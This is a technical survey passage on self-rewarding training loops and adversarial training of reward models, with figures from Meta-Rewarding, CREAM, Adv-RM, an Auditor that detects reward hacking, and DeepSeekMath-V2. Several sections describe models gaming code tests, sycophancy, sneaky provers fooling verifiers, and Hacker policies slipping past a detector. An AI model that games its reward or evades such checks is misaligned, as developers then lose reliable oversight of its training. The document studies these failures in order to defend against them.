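Most of the improvement happened without the third role, and the remaining difference of about four points is hard to attribute because the two runs used different length control. Meta-Rewarding used a ρ of 0.32 in rounds 2 and 3 and 0.4 in round 4, while the self-rewarding run used 0 until round 4 and then 0.1. Using 0.3 in round 4 brought the self-rewarding run only to 35.8%, so stronger length control in that round alone doesn't close the gap, though it may have made a difference in the earlier rounds. On Arena-Hard, a test with more difficult questions, Meta-Rewarding finished at 29.1% and self-rewarding at 27.3%, each with a margin of error of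 about two points.

The judge's agreement with people peaked in round 2 and then fell to roughly where it had started. The researchers think this is because the model's answers had become less like the human-written ones in the test. In another test, each judge picked the best and worst of seven answers from the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and GPT-4 then compared the two. In round 2, GPT-4 agreed with the Meta-Rewarding judge 61.6% of the time and with the self-rewarding judge 54.9% of the time. By round 4, the figures were 64.5% and 64.4%. The third role may have improved the judge early on, but its advantage on this test didn't last.

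### The judge's scores drift upwards

The meta-judge compares two judgments of the same answer. If the judge scored answers too high as often as too low, the higher score would be the more accurate one about half the time. The meta-judge picked the judgment with the higher score in 63% of comparisons in round 1 and 98% in round 2, after one round of training.

By then the meta-judge was nearly always choosing the higher grade, and DPO was training the judge to give higher grades. The judge's mean score for a fixed set of answers from the original model rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds. Because the answers were the same each time, the whole increase came from the judge.

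Scores cannot exceed 5, so a judge that averages 4.7 has little room to separate good answers from very good ones. Without that limit, an equal rise in every score would do no harm, because DPO uses only which answer is chosen and which is rejected. The judge began to give fractional scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions call for whole points, and these preserved some distinctions. The researchers still report that the rising scores made it harder for the judge to tell answers apart.

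The meta-judge also became strongly biased toward whichever judgment came first. When two judgments gave the same score, it picked the first one 48% of the time in round 1 and 88% in round 2, despite the correction for position. The researchers say this bias hindered further improvement in round 3. They trained the judge only in the first two rounds and used answer pairs alone in rounds 3 and 4.

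### CREAM compares each grader with the one before

When two answers are about equally good, a grader forced to choose between them often picks one arbitrarily. DPO then trains the model to prefer that answer as strongly as if it were clearly better. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argue that this overconfidence lets bias accumulate over rounds, particularly in models with around 7 billion parameters.

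Their method has the previous round's model rank the answers as well as the current one. Agreement between the two rankings gives a consistency rate C, which determines how much weight the labels get:

loss = C × (DPO loss with the label as given) + (1 − C) × (DPO loss with the label reversed)

When C is 1, this is ordinary DPO, and the loss keeps falling as the model assigns a higher probability to the chosen answer being better. When C is 0.8, the loss is lowest when that probability is 80%, so training on the pair doesn't raise it any further. When C is 0.5, the pair trains the model to rate the two answers as equally good.

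CREAM scores each answer with DPO's implicit reward, which requires only the answer's probabilities under the current and reference models. The model therefore doesn't have to write out a grade, which small models do badly. In a test on Llama 3, plain self-rewarding got worse on four of five benchmarks between its second and third iterations, while CREAM improved on all five.

Comparing successive graders works best against unstable judgments, such as those between nearly equal answers. It works much less well against a bias the model had from the start, because the two graders are the same network one round of training apart and will usually share that bias. Wang, He and colleagues prove that the basic procedure converges, but this means only that the training loss settles, so the model can still end up with preferences that people don't share.

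### Chosen and rejected answers grow alike

Self-rewarding can also run short of useful pairs because, as the model improves, the worst of several samples gets better along with the best, leaving less difference for DPO to learn from. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured this with Llama 3.1 8B, using GPT-4o-mini to score the answers so that the standard stayed the same. Over four rounds, the score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two answers became more similar.

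The DPO update shows why this matters. For each pair, training changes the model's weights in the direction

β × (1 − σ(r̂)) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

Here π is the probability the model gives an answer, and β is a constant that sets how closely the model stays to the reference. The gradient ∇ log π(answer) is the change in the weights that most quickly makes that answer more likely. The quantity r̂ is β times the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards, so it measures how strongly the model already prefers the chosen one.

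At the start of a round, the model and the reference are identical, so r̂ is zero and 1 − σ(r̂) is 0.5 for every pair. The similarity of the answers instead affects the expression in square brackets, which subtracts the change that would make the rejected answer more likely from the change that would make the chosen answer more likely. If the answers are nearly the same, the two changes nearly cancel.

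The log-probability of a condolence letter is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If two letters differ only in their last sentence, the earlier words add the same amount to both sums and cancel when the letters are compared, so the model can learn only from the last sentence.

Wang, Wang and colleagues express this as a bound. The size of the bracketed difference is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers, so it goes to zero as the representations converge. They conclude that the gradient vanishes and training collapses.

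Their measurements show a milder effect. In plain self-rewarding, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 13.3% after the first round to 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9% in the next three. The Arena-Hard score fell from 9.4 to 8.8 in the last round, but that change is within the margin of error. The model was still improving on AlpacaEval when the experiment ended, even though the gap between chosen and rejected answers had almost disappeared.

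Small gradients alone may not stop learning, since widely used optimisers such as Adam rescale them. Noise is probably a bigger problem, because the grader mislabels close pairs more often.

Self-rewarding seems to require training on rejected answers as well as good ones. Yuan and colleagues tried fine-tuning only on 11,254 answers that the model had given a perfect score. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%, so it had not improved.

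### Keeping the contrast with older and newer models

Temporal Self-Rewarding restores the difference by taking answers from other versions of the model. Each round has two phases:

1. **Anchored rejection.** The current model and the original fine-tuned model each write seven answers, and the current model scores them all. The best answer from the current model is the chosen one. The worst answer from the original model is the rejected one, unless the current model wrote something worse. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
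2. **Future-guided choice.** The future model writes seven more answers. If the best of them outscores the chosen answer, it takes that answer's place. DPO then trains the current model on the revised pairs, and the future model is no longer needed.

Each round of this method trains two models, so the researchers compared two rounds of it with four of plain self-rewarding. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method's length-controlled win rate was 27.9%, against 19.9% for plain self-rewarding. Four rounds of anchored rejection alone reached 25.7%, which suggests that the old rejected answers provide most of the benefit. The full method's advantage was larger with Qwen2.5-7B (34.0% against 21.5%) and smaller with Llama 3.1 70B (38.7% against 35.6%).

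Anchoring has its own risk, because if the rejected answer comes from the original model and the chosen one from a later model, the pair reflects every change between the two models, including changes unrelated to quality. For instance, once answers have started to lengthen, the chosen answer will tend to be longer. In this experiment, the average answer grew from 1,324 characters before self-rewarding to 2,063 after two rounds of the temporal method, compared with 1,882 after four rounds of plain self-rewarding.

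In the paper's test of an outside judge, the conclusion depends on whether the win rate is controlled for answer length. The researchers replaced the model's own grading with Auto-J, a separately trained judge with 13 billion parameters. Between the first and second rounds of the temporal method, the ordinary win rate rose from 31.3% to 35.4%, while the length-controlled rate fell from 26.6% to 19.9%. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude from the ordinary win rates that a stronger outside judge does better than self-grading, but self-grading had the higher length-controlled rate, at 27.9%.

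Xu and colleagues take the opposite approach and make the answers in each pair more alike as training goes on. Their method needs no grader because it prompts the model to write one answer that deserves 10 out of 10 and another that deserves a lower score, then marks the first as chosen. The lower score is 3 in the first round, 5 in the second and 9 in the third, because they expect obvious differences to stop being informative once the model has learned them. Their best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 34.5%, with models based on Mistral-7B that had already been trained on outside preference data.

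The two approaches are easier to reconcile if the main problem is wrong labels. In self-rewarding, a noisy grader has to judge which of two similar answers is better. In Xu and colleagues' method, the instructions determine the label before the model writes either answer. Close pairs can therefore still be useful, as long as the model does write a slightly worse answer when asked for one.

### Theory and later rounds in 2026

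Yuan and colleagues left open the effects of longer training, and the Meta-Rewarding and Temporal Self-Rewarding experiments ran for at most four rounds. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes repeated training theoretically. It defines an answer's reward as its log-probability under the current model, so the model gives higher rewards to answers it was already more likely to write.

If training maximises that reward with the usual KL penalty, at a weight of 1, the best new policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the square of its old one. If a prompt has two possible answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the more likely one rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. This helps if the model's most likely answer is usually right, but when that answer is wrong, training makes the model more certain of it. Self-rewarding with a judge may not follow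 this pattern exactly, because a written grade can differ from the model's own probabilities.

*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) gives an example of trouble in a second round. The researchers used language-model judges to label pairs for DPO, aiming to make a model's writing more colloquial. The prompts asked for about 300 characters, but the median answer had 151 characters after the first round, on 89 pairs, and 75 after the second, on 240 pairs.

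The judges' preference for brevity explains the drop. They chose the shorter answer in 68% of the pairs on which the judgments agreed, and the model learned from DPO to shorten its answers in general. Balancing lengths across the whole dataset didn't help, because DPO uses the difference within each pair. Even when the two answers in every pair were within 30 characters of each other, the model's answers remained too short. The researchers think this is because colloquial writing tends to be brief, so the model learned brevity along with the style.

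What worked better was a second term in the loss that rewards the model for giving the chosen answer a high probability in its own right:

loss = DPO loss − w × (average log-probability per token of the chosen answer)

DPO alone uses only the difference between the two answers, so it can push the model towards text unlike either of them. The added term keeps the model close to the chosen answers. With w at 0.3, the median length recovered to 173 characters, but the colloquial style disappeared. With w at 0.1, the median was 156 characters and the style survived. That second model's win rate on held-out prompts was 77%, below the 83% that the first-round model achieved with far fewer pairs.

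## Training the reward model on answers that fool it

A policy that trains against a flawed reward model tends to find answers that score well without being good. Developers can look for such answers, mark them as rejected and add them to the reward model's training data. They usually train a second language model, the generator, to find these answers. It earns reward for answers that the reward model overrates, so once the reward model stops overrating one kind, the generator has to find another.

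The reward model can't label these answers itself, because the useful ones are those it gets wrong. In repeated RLHF, people provide the correct labels. The methods below mostly replace people with an answer key, a second model or a fixed rule.

### Two precursors from 2024

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, in which a language model competes with its own previous version. The data are prompts with human-written answers. In each round, the previous version answers the same prompts. The human answer becomes the chosen one and the model's answer the rejected one. The new version then trains on

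loss = −log σ( β log [π_new(h) / π_old(h)] − β log [π_new(m) / π_old(m)] )

where h is the human answer, m is the model's answer, π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the two versions give an answer, and β is a constant. This is the DPO loss with the previous version as the reference model.

Learning stops once the model's answers match the human ones. At the start of a round the two versions are identical, so training changes the weights in a direction proportional to

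average of ∇ log π(h) − average of ∇ log π(m)

The second average is always zero. A model's probabilities sum to 1, so a change that makes some of its answers more likely makes others less likely, and the effects cancel. If human answers occur with the same frequencies as the model's, the first average is zero too, and the model has nothing left to learn.

In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model and 50,000 model-written answers, one round of SPIN did about as well as DPO with 62,000 new examples. The second round did better than DPO on most test datasets. However, SPIN labels answers by who wrote them, not by how good they are, so if the model writes a better answer than the person did, SPIN still marks it as rejected.

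*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) added an opponent that tries to deceive. One language model, the prover, solves grade-school maths problems in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, accepts, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using the known answers as labels. The researchers wanted solutions that people can check easily, but found a tension between that aim and getting the most answers right. They left problems with few or no known answers to future work.

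Other methods have "self-play" in their names but rely on a fixed outside grader. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), a policy improves against its own earlier version while a separate preference model chooses the better responses. *S-SPPO* (2026) gives PairRM, an off-the-shelf reward model, as an example of such a grader.

### Who plays and what each player earns

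*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) sets up the game for mathematics. A process reward model evaluates each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The generator and reward model both start from Llama 3.1 8B. The generator receives a correct step from a worked solution and rewrites it to contain an error. The reward model receives the question, the solution so far and the new step, and classifies the step as correct or incorrect.

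| Generator's step | Reward model's verdict | Generator earns | Reward model earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The generator loses a point whenever a step it has changed is still correct, and it gains only when it writes a wrong step that the reward model accepts.

A program labels the new step by comparing it with the original step, which is correct. It first checks that the new step is a plausible variant, for example, that it is between half and twice the original's length. It then looks for evidence of an error, such as algebra that no longer gives the same result or units that don't match.

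### Why the label decides whether errors shrink

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 answers, half of them good and half bad. The reward model misjudges 10% of each half, the labeller misjudges 2% of each half, and their errors are independent. The developer collects every answer that the reward model accepts and the labeller rejects.

The reward model accepts 500 of the 5,000 bad answers, and the labeller correctly rejects 490 of those. It also accepts 4,500 of the 5,000 good answers, and the labeller wrongly rejects 90 of those. The developer therefore collects 580 answers, of which 90, or 16%, have the wrong label, even though the labeller is wrong only 2% of the time.

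| Reward model's error rate | 10% | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers collected | 490 | 98 | 49 |
| Good answers collected by mistake | 90 | 98 | 99 |
| Share of wrong labels | 16% | 50% | 67% |

At first most of the labels are right, and the reward model improves. By the time it is as accurate as the labeller, half of the new labels are wrong, and in further rounds it learns the labeller's mistakes. The search makes this worse than it would be with random answers, because the search concentrates on answers where the reward model and the labeller disagree.

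The loop therefore reduces an error only when the labeller judges the answer correctly. If the reward model and the labeller make the same mistake, the answer never enters the training data and the error remains.

### Labels from a worked solution

In Juneja and colleagues' experiments, the two players trained in turns, each getting five updates while the other stayed fixed. The generator's errors became harder to spot as training went on. On one probability problem, it first made a simple counting error, later misread the question, and later still did every calculation correctly but took a plain average where the problem required a weighted one.

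The researchers used the finished reward model to guide other language models as they solved problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points across four solvers and five benchmarks, compared with ReST-MCTS, a reward model trained on solutions from a tree search. Plain averages of the scores in their results table give a smaller gain of about 2.3 points.

They also used it to train a policy, Gemma 3 12B, alongside a reward for correct final answers.

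| Reward used to train Gemma 3 12B | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.8% | 43.2% |
| Final answer only | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| With the ReST-MCTS reward model | 83.0% | 51.6% |
| With the adversarially trained reward model | 86.8% | 58.6% |

The reward model trained on problems from the same collection as MATH500, whereas JEEBench's problems come from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The larger gain on JEEBench suggests that the reward model learned more than the quirks of its training problems. However, the policy's reward was the sum of the reward model's probabilities over all steps, so a policy could also increase its reward by writing more steps.

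The game needs careful tuning. When the researchers removed both an optimiser designed for games and an entropy bonus that keeps the two players' choices varied, accuracy on MATH with GPT-OSS-20B as the solver fell from 91.0% to 83.6%. ReST-MCTS, which has no adversary, also reached 91.0%, so an unstable game can do worse than fixed training data.

Juneja and colleagues also offer a proof that training converges to an equilibrium, in which neither player would gain by changing its strategy alone. The proof holds only if the terms that keep each player near its starting point outweigh the players' effect on each other. In a simplified version of the game, where the generator only chooses whether to write a wrong step, the settings used in the experiments make those terms much too weak. The researchers say they don't claim to find the equilibrium.

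### Labels from two reward models that disagree

Most open-ended answers can't be compared with a worked solution. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model instead. Their method, Adv-RM, trains the generator on this reward:

- **If R₁ > T:** R₁ − λR₂
- **Otherwise:** R₁ − C

R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, and R₂ is the score from the second one. T is the average R₁ score of ordinary answers to the same prompt, and C is a constant that keeps the reward in the second case below the reward in the first. The weight λ was between 8 and 12. The generator therefore gets the highest reward for answers that the first reward model rates above average and the second rates very low.

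The researchers keep the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly and mark them as rejected. They pair each with an ordinary answer that has an above-average R₁ score, which they mark as chosen. No person checks these labels. To test whether disagreement indicates poor quality, the researchers used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Disagreement was a useful warning mainly when it was extreme. Its correlation with quality was −0.70 among the generator's answers, but almost zero (−0.05) among ordinary answers.

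Human evaluators checked a sample of attacks on three leading reward models. Depending on the reward model, they judged 79% to 100% of the attacks to be worse than an ordinary answer that the reward model had scored lower. The attacks included answers with repetition, irrelevant text or missing punctuation. Language-model judges were less reliable. For one reward model, people judged 83% of the attacks successful, but a judge based on Llama 405B agreed on only 24%, so a developer who took labels from that judge would have missed most of the flaws.

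Adv-RM adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original human preference data and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the final reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. In the test with a stand-in for true quality, their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was delaying overoptimisation. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, against 224 for ordinary RLHF.

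Two reward models trained on similar data may have the same bias, and Adv-RM's reward steers the generator away from it. Suppose each score is the sum of the answer's quality q, a shared bias b and that model's own error, e₁ or e₂. With λ at 10, the generator earns

R₁ − 10R₂ = −9(q + b) + e₁ − 10e₂

The model that writes the answers loses nine points for every point that the reward models' shared bias adds to an answer's score. If both reward models overrate long answers, it scores better by writing short ones, so the rejected answers will tend to be short. Training a reward model on those rejections could strengthen its bias toward long answers. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses flaws common to all the reward models, although answers grew little longer in their test, which used a stand-in for quality.

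### A separate detector

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model frozen and train a detector, the Auditor, to recognise answers that exploit it. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and outputs A, the probability that an answer is genuinely good. The generator, which they call the Hacker, earns

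reward model's score + 0.5 × log A − KL penalty

It therefore looks for answers that score highly and also get past the Auditor.

The Auditor's examples of genuine answers are ones that people preferred and that also passed a task-specific check. Its examples of exploits come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good. The researchers therefore select as exploits only answers that score well above the human-preferred answer and whose activations differ from the rejected answer's in a direction unlike the difference between chosen and rejected answers. A good answer of an unfamiliar kind could still meet both conditions and be mislabeled as an exploit.

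When the Auditor is ready, the researchers freeze it and train the policy on

reward = reward model's score × A^γ

with γ at 2 or 3. In a test on high-scoring answers, genuine ones had an average score of 0.91 and an average A of 0.89. Exploits had 0.89 and 0.21. With γ at 2, an answer with the first pair of values earns 0.72 and one with the second pair earns 0.04. The formula needs positive scores, since multiplying a negative score by a small A would bring it closer to zero and so raise it. Scores from a Bradley-Terry model have no natural zero, so a developer has to set one first.

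The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing visible code tests without solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Gaming of code tests | Hidden code tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| RLHF without a KL penalty | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
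| RLHF with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The last two rows use the same kind of Hacker data, so the difference between them comes from how the researchers used it. They argue that a policy can eventually get around a retrained reward model, while the Auditor checks every answer throughout training. But the Auditor is also frozen during that training, so a policy could get around it too. A simpler explanation is that the Auditor trained over many rounds against a Hacker that kept adapting to it, while the reward model was retrained only once.

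Even with the Auditor, the policy gamed the code tests in 18.4% of cases, nearly five times the rate before RLHF.

### Edits that should never raise a score

A learned generator isn't always necessary. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, make scripted changes to existing answers, such as typing errors, word swaps and unrelated sentences. The label comes from a rule that these changes should never improve an answer's score. During training, the reward model pays a penalty of

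max(0, score of the edited answer − score of the original)²

The penalty is zero if the edit lowers the score or leaves it the same. The rule will sometimes be wrong, since deleting a word can improve a sentence, but it doesn't depend on any model's rating of quality. Its weakness is that it covers only changes a script can make.

Tamber and colleagues trained policies based on Llama 3.1 8B using reward models with and without this protection. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the policy from the protected reward model was preferred in 46.3% of comparisons and the other in 42.6%, with the rest tied. With a stronger KL penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Both differences were statistically significant. The policies from the protected reward models also stayed closer to their starting point, which is consistent with fewer exploits being available.

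A more heavily protected reward model gave similar results, even though it predicted held-out preferences less accurately than the unprotected one. Accuracy on ordinary pairs can therefore be a poor guide to how well a reward model will perform in policy training.

### Testing a rubric before training on it

Some developers replace the reward model with a prompted judge and a rubric, a weighted list of what an answer should include and avoid. If a language model also writes the rubric, a policy may earn points by naming the expected topics without saying anything useful about them. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, test each rubric before the policy trains on it:

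1. A model reads the task and the rubric and writes an answer that is as useless as possible while meeting as many criteria as it can.
2. The same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric.
3. A judge scores both. If the honest answer doesn't win by at least 0.20, the rubric needs repair.
4. The model proposes new criteria, and the method keeps only those that favour the honest answer.
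5. The adversary attacks the revised version. The method adopts the revision if it reduces the adversary's lead.

Each task gets at most two repairs and then enters the training data, even if the adversary can still win. The successful attacks also inform the instructions for writing later tasks and rubrics.

By this test, nearly 99% of the original rubrics could be exploited. The test is strict, since a rubric also fails if the honest answer wins by only a small margin. About a third of the 12,147 exploits found in training contained wrong statements that no criterion penalised, and another third took advantage of loose wording.

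On HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks written by physicians, a 9-billion-parameter model trained with the full method scored 10.9 points higher than one trained on unrepaired tasks and rubrics. A version of the method that had no adversary but still improved its tasks and rubrics over time kept most of that gain, coming within 2.7 points of the full method.

The instructions determine the label here, as in Self-Taught Evaluators. The honest answer is probably better than a deliberately useless one, but it can still contain errors. If the honest answer recommends an outdated treatment that the useless answer leaves out, a new criterion could reward that recommendation and still pass the check in step 4.

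### Flaws the generator never finds

A reward model can learn only from the exploits the generator produces, and generators tend to repeat the ones that work. Bukharin and colleagues got the best policies with about 1,000 adversarial pairs and worse policies with more, which they attribute to a lack of variety in the pairs.

Juneja and colleagues found a gap of this kind in their reward model. The model repeatedly accepted solutions that used a theorem whose conditions weren't met, such as a test for alternating series on a series that doesn't strictly alternate. They suspect their generator rarely managed to produce such errors. In a separate comparison, enlarging the generator helped more than enlarging the reward model.

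Protection against one kind of attack often doesn't extend to others. Tamber and colleagues measured how often an attacker with up to 512 rounds of edits could make a rejected answer outscore the chosen one. For attacks that inserted sentences, they instead measured how often the insertion raised a good answer's score.

| Reward model trained against | Typing errors and word changes | Swaps guided by the reward model's gradients | Swaps proposed by a language model | Inserted sentences |
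|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Several kinds together | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Even the combined training barely reduced the success rate of word swaps proposed by a language model, though the attacker needed an average of 83 edits instead of 49. In ordinary RLHF, the policy is trained under a KL penalty and doesn't search for single-word changes this way, so these success rates overstate the danger there.

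Beigi and colleagues' Auditor shows a similar pattern. When trained on either sycophancy or excessive length, it was fairly good at detecting the other. It did only slightly to moderately better than chance when trained on either of these and tested on code gaming, or the reverse. Exploitation spread more easily than detection. Training a Hacker only to game code tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. Developers therefore can't assume that a defence will spread as far as the behaviour it is meant to prevent.

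### Forgetting earlier flaws

Once the reward model catches an exploit, the generator stops using it, and the exploit disappears from new training data. A reward model trained only on the latest answers may then forget the exploit, which lets the generator return to it later. The two models can repeat this cycle, each beating the other's latest version, without any lasting improvement.

The usual remedy is to keep old examples. Bukharin and colleagues add each round's pairs to the existing dataset and retrain from scratch. In Juneja and colleagues' method, half of the reward model's data are correct steps, and the other half are wrong steps from current and past generators.

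Beigi and colleagues store up to 1,000 past Hacker answers that the Auditor failed to detect. When they cut the store to 250, the rate of code gaming after policy training rose from 18.4% to 25.0%, and sycophancy rose from 36.4% to 40.7%. Doubling the store to 2,000 made almost no difference. When the store is full, the method removes the answers that the Auditor now detects easily. This leaves room for harder cases, but it also removes the examples that would keep the Auditor from forgetting how to detect the easy ones.

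### Automating the labels for mathematical proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a large system in which a model's own proofs expose its grader's mistakes. The proofs are in ordinary mathematical language, so no program can check them. Mathematicians supplied the labels at first, and the team at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, then automated the labeling in stages.

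The team collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of the proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for serious flaws. The team then trained a verifier to list any flaws in each proof and score it. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

Under this reward, the verifier could earn full reward for correctly giving a flawed proof a low score, even if it invented the flaw it reported. Experts therefore also scored the verifier's written analyses, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. After the team included the meta-verifier's verdict in the verifier's reward, the average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier produced these quality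 scores, so they may overstate the improvement.

The verifier then became the reward model for a proof writer, which has to assess its own proof as well:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

A writer that submits a seriously flawed proof and labels it perfect gets no reward if the verifier catches the flaws, but can get the full reward of 1 if the verifier misses them. If the writer accurately reports the flaws, it gets up to 0.24. Unlike the generators above, the writer has no instruction to deceive, but training still favours flawed proofs that the verifier accepts, which are the ones the verifier most needs to learn from.

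Experts needed more and more time to label such proofs as the problems became harder. The team first gave them several verifier analyses of each proof to speed up their work, and then automated the labels:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times, independently.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem, also several times, and a majority decides whether the problem is real.
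3. If enough analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis finds a real problem, the proof gets a 1.
5. The team discards any other proof or sends it to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts checked these proofs, so the results show that the system as a whole can write correct proofs, but not how much the automated rounds contributed. The model also used far more computation on these tests than on an ordinary answer, since it wrote and revised many proofs of each problem and analysed each proof 64 times.

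The automatic labels are most likely to be wrong on the hardest proofs. Suppose a proof contains one flaw, each analysis has a 10% chance of finding it, and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes. With 30 independent analyses and a rule that at least two must find the flaw, the proof has an 82% chance of getting the right label. It has a 14% chance of ending up among the doubtful cases and a 4% chance of passing as perfect. If each analysis has only a 1% chance of finding the flaw, the proof's chance of passing as perfect rises to 74%.

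Training on that label teaches the verifier to accept the flaw, and the writer then earns full reward for repeating it. From the second round on, the verifier also starts from a model trained in both writing and checking proofs, so the two may miss the same flaws. Step 5 offers little protection, because it sends experts only the proofs on which the analyses raised an unresolved doubt. To find flaws that the analyses missed, experts would have to check a sample of the proofs that passed without objection. Shao and colleagues report good agreement between the automatic labels and expert judgment in quality checks, but they give no figures.

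## How a grading bias grows from round to round

Whether a loop damps or amplifies a grading bias depends on how strongly the grader's labels pass it on to the next grader and how many labels come from elsewhere. The following model is an illustration with made-up numbers:

bias after a round = g × (1 − a) × bias before it

The bias is the grader's chance of picking the longer of two equally good answers, minus 0.5. The factor g measures how strongly self-made labels pass the bias on, and a is the share of labels that come from an outside source without the bias. The table uses g = 1.3 and a starting bias of 0.10.

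| Share of outside labels (a) | Start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Without outside labels, the grader eventually picks the longer answer 87% of the time. The bias shrinks when g × (1 − a) is below 1, which for this g means when a is above 0.23.

A g of 1 means the next grader copies the bias exactly, as in the earlier example with the best and worst of eight answers. g is below 1 when the grader learns only part of the bias, and above 1 when training exaggerates what the labels favour. In the two-answer example from *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, the more likely answer's margin above 50% nearly doubled in the first round but grew by a factor of only 1.4 in the third. This margin can't exceed 50 points, so a constant g can describe only the early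 rounds.

The formula also assumes that no new bias enters after the start. If the grader acquired a further 0.02 of the same bias each round, the bias would grow even in a loop with 30% outside labels, which would otherwise shrink it. The bias would rise from 0.10 towards 0.22, the level at which each round removes as much as it adds.

### A preference pair does not show why an answer won

A preference pair records which answer won but not the reason, and two answers usually differ in many ways at once. Suppose a reward model computes its score as

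score = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × length

and that in every training pair, the chosen answer leads by one unit on both features. The predicted probability that it wins then depends only on w₁ + w₂. Weights of 1 and 0 give 73%, and so do weights of 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5. The pairs can't distinguish a judge who cares about accuracy from one who cares about length.

Suppose a reward model scores answers on accuracy and length, and the two features differ by the same amount in every training pair. If both weights start at zero, every update raises them equally, because the update to each weight is proportional to the difference in its feature. The reward model would then give half its weight to length, even if the judge cared only about accuracy. Only pairs in which the more accurate answer isn't also the longer one, such as a short accurate answer against a long inaccurate one, would correct this.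 The policy writes both answers, so the way it tends to write determines how often such pairs occur.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) finds that training can amplify a trait that is more common in a model's better answers, even when the grader doesn't favour that trait.

### Length, hedging and style in current reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and the newest reward models still have biases of this kind. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led RewardBench 2 at the time. For grade-school maths problems, they compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length (171 words on average) and with a wordier version of the correct one (477 words on average). A reward model that judged only correctness would prefer both versions to the wrong answer equally often.

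The oldest of the five, based on a model called DeBERTa, usually preferred the wordy correct answers but did no better than chance with the ordinary ones. Several newer models had the opposite bias and penalised long answers enough to prefer some short wrong ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward length and seem to have overcorrected. The growth model treats a bias in either direction the same way, so a loop could equally amplify a bias toward short answers.

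All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure." Putting the hedge before a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained against such a reward model learns to sound certain whether or not it is right.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. They found the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates, for example, hedged answers from plain ones, and subtracted it. This worked for length, hedging and answer position, but not well for sycophancy or for the reward models' tendency to reward or penalise text that resembles the style of particular language models.

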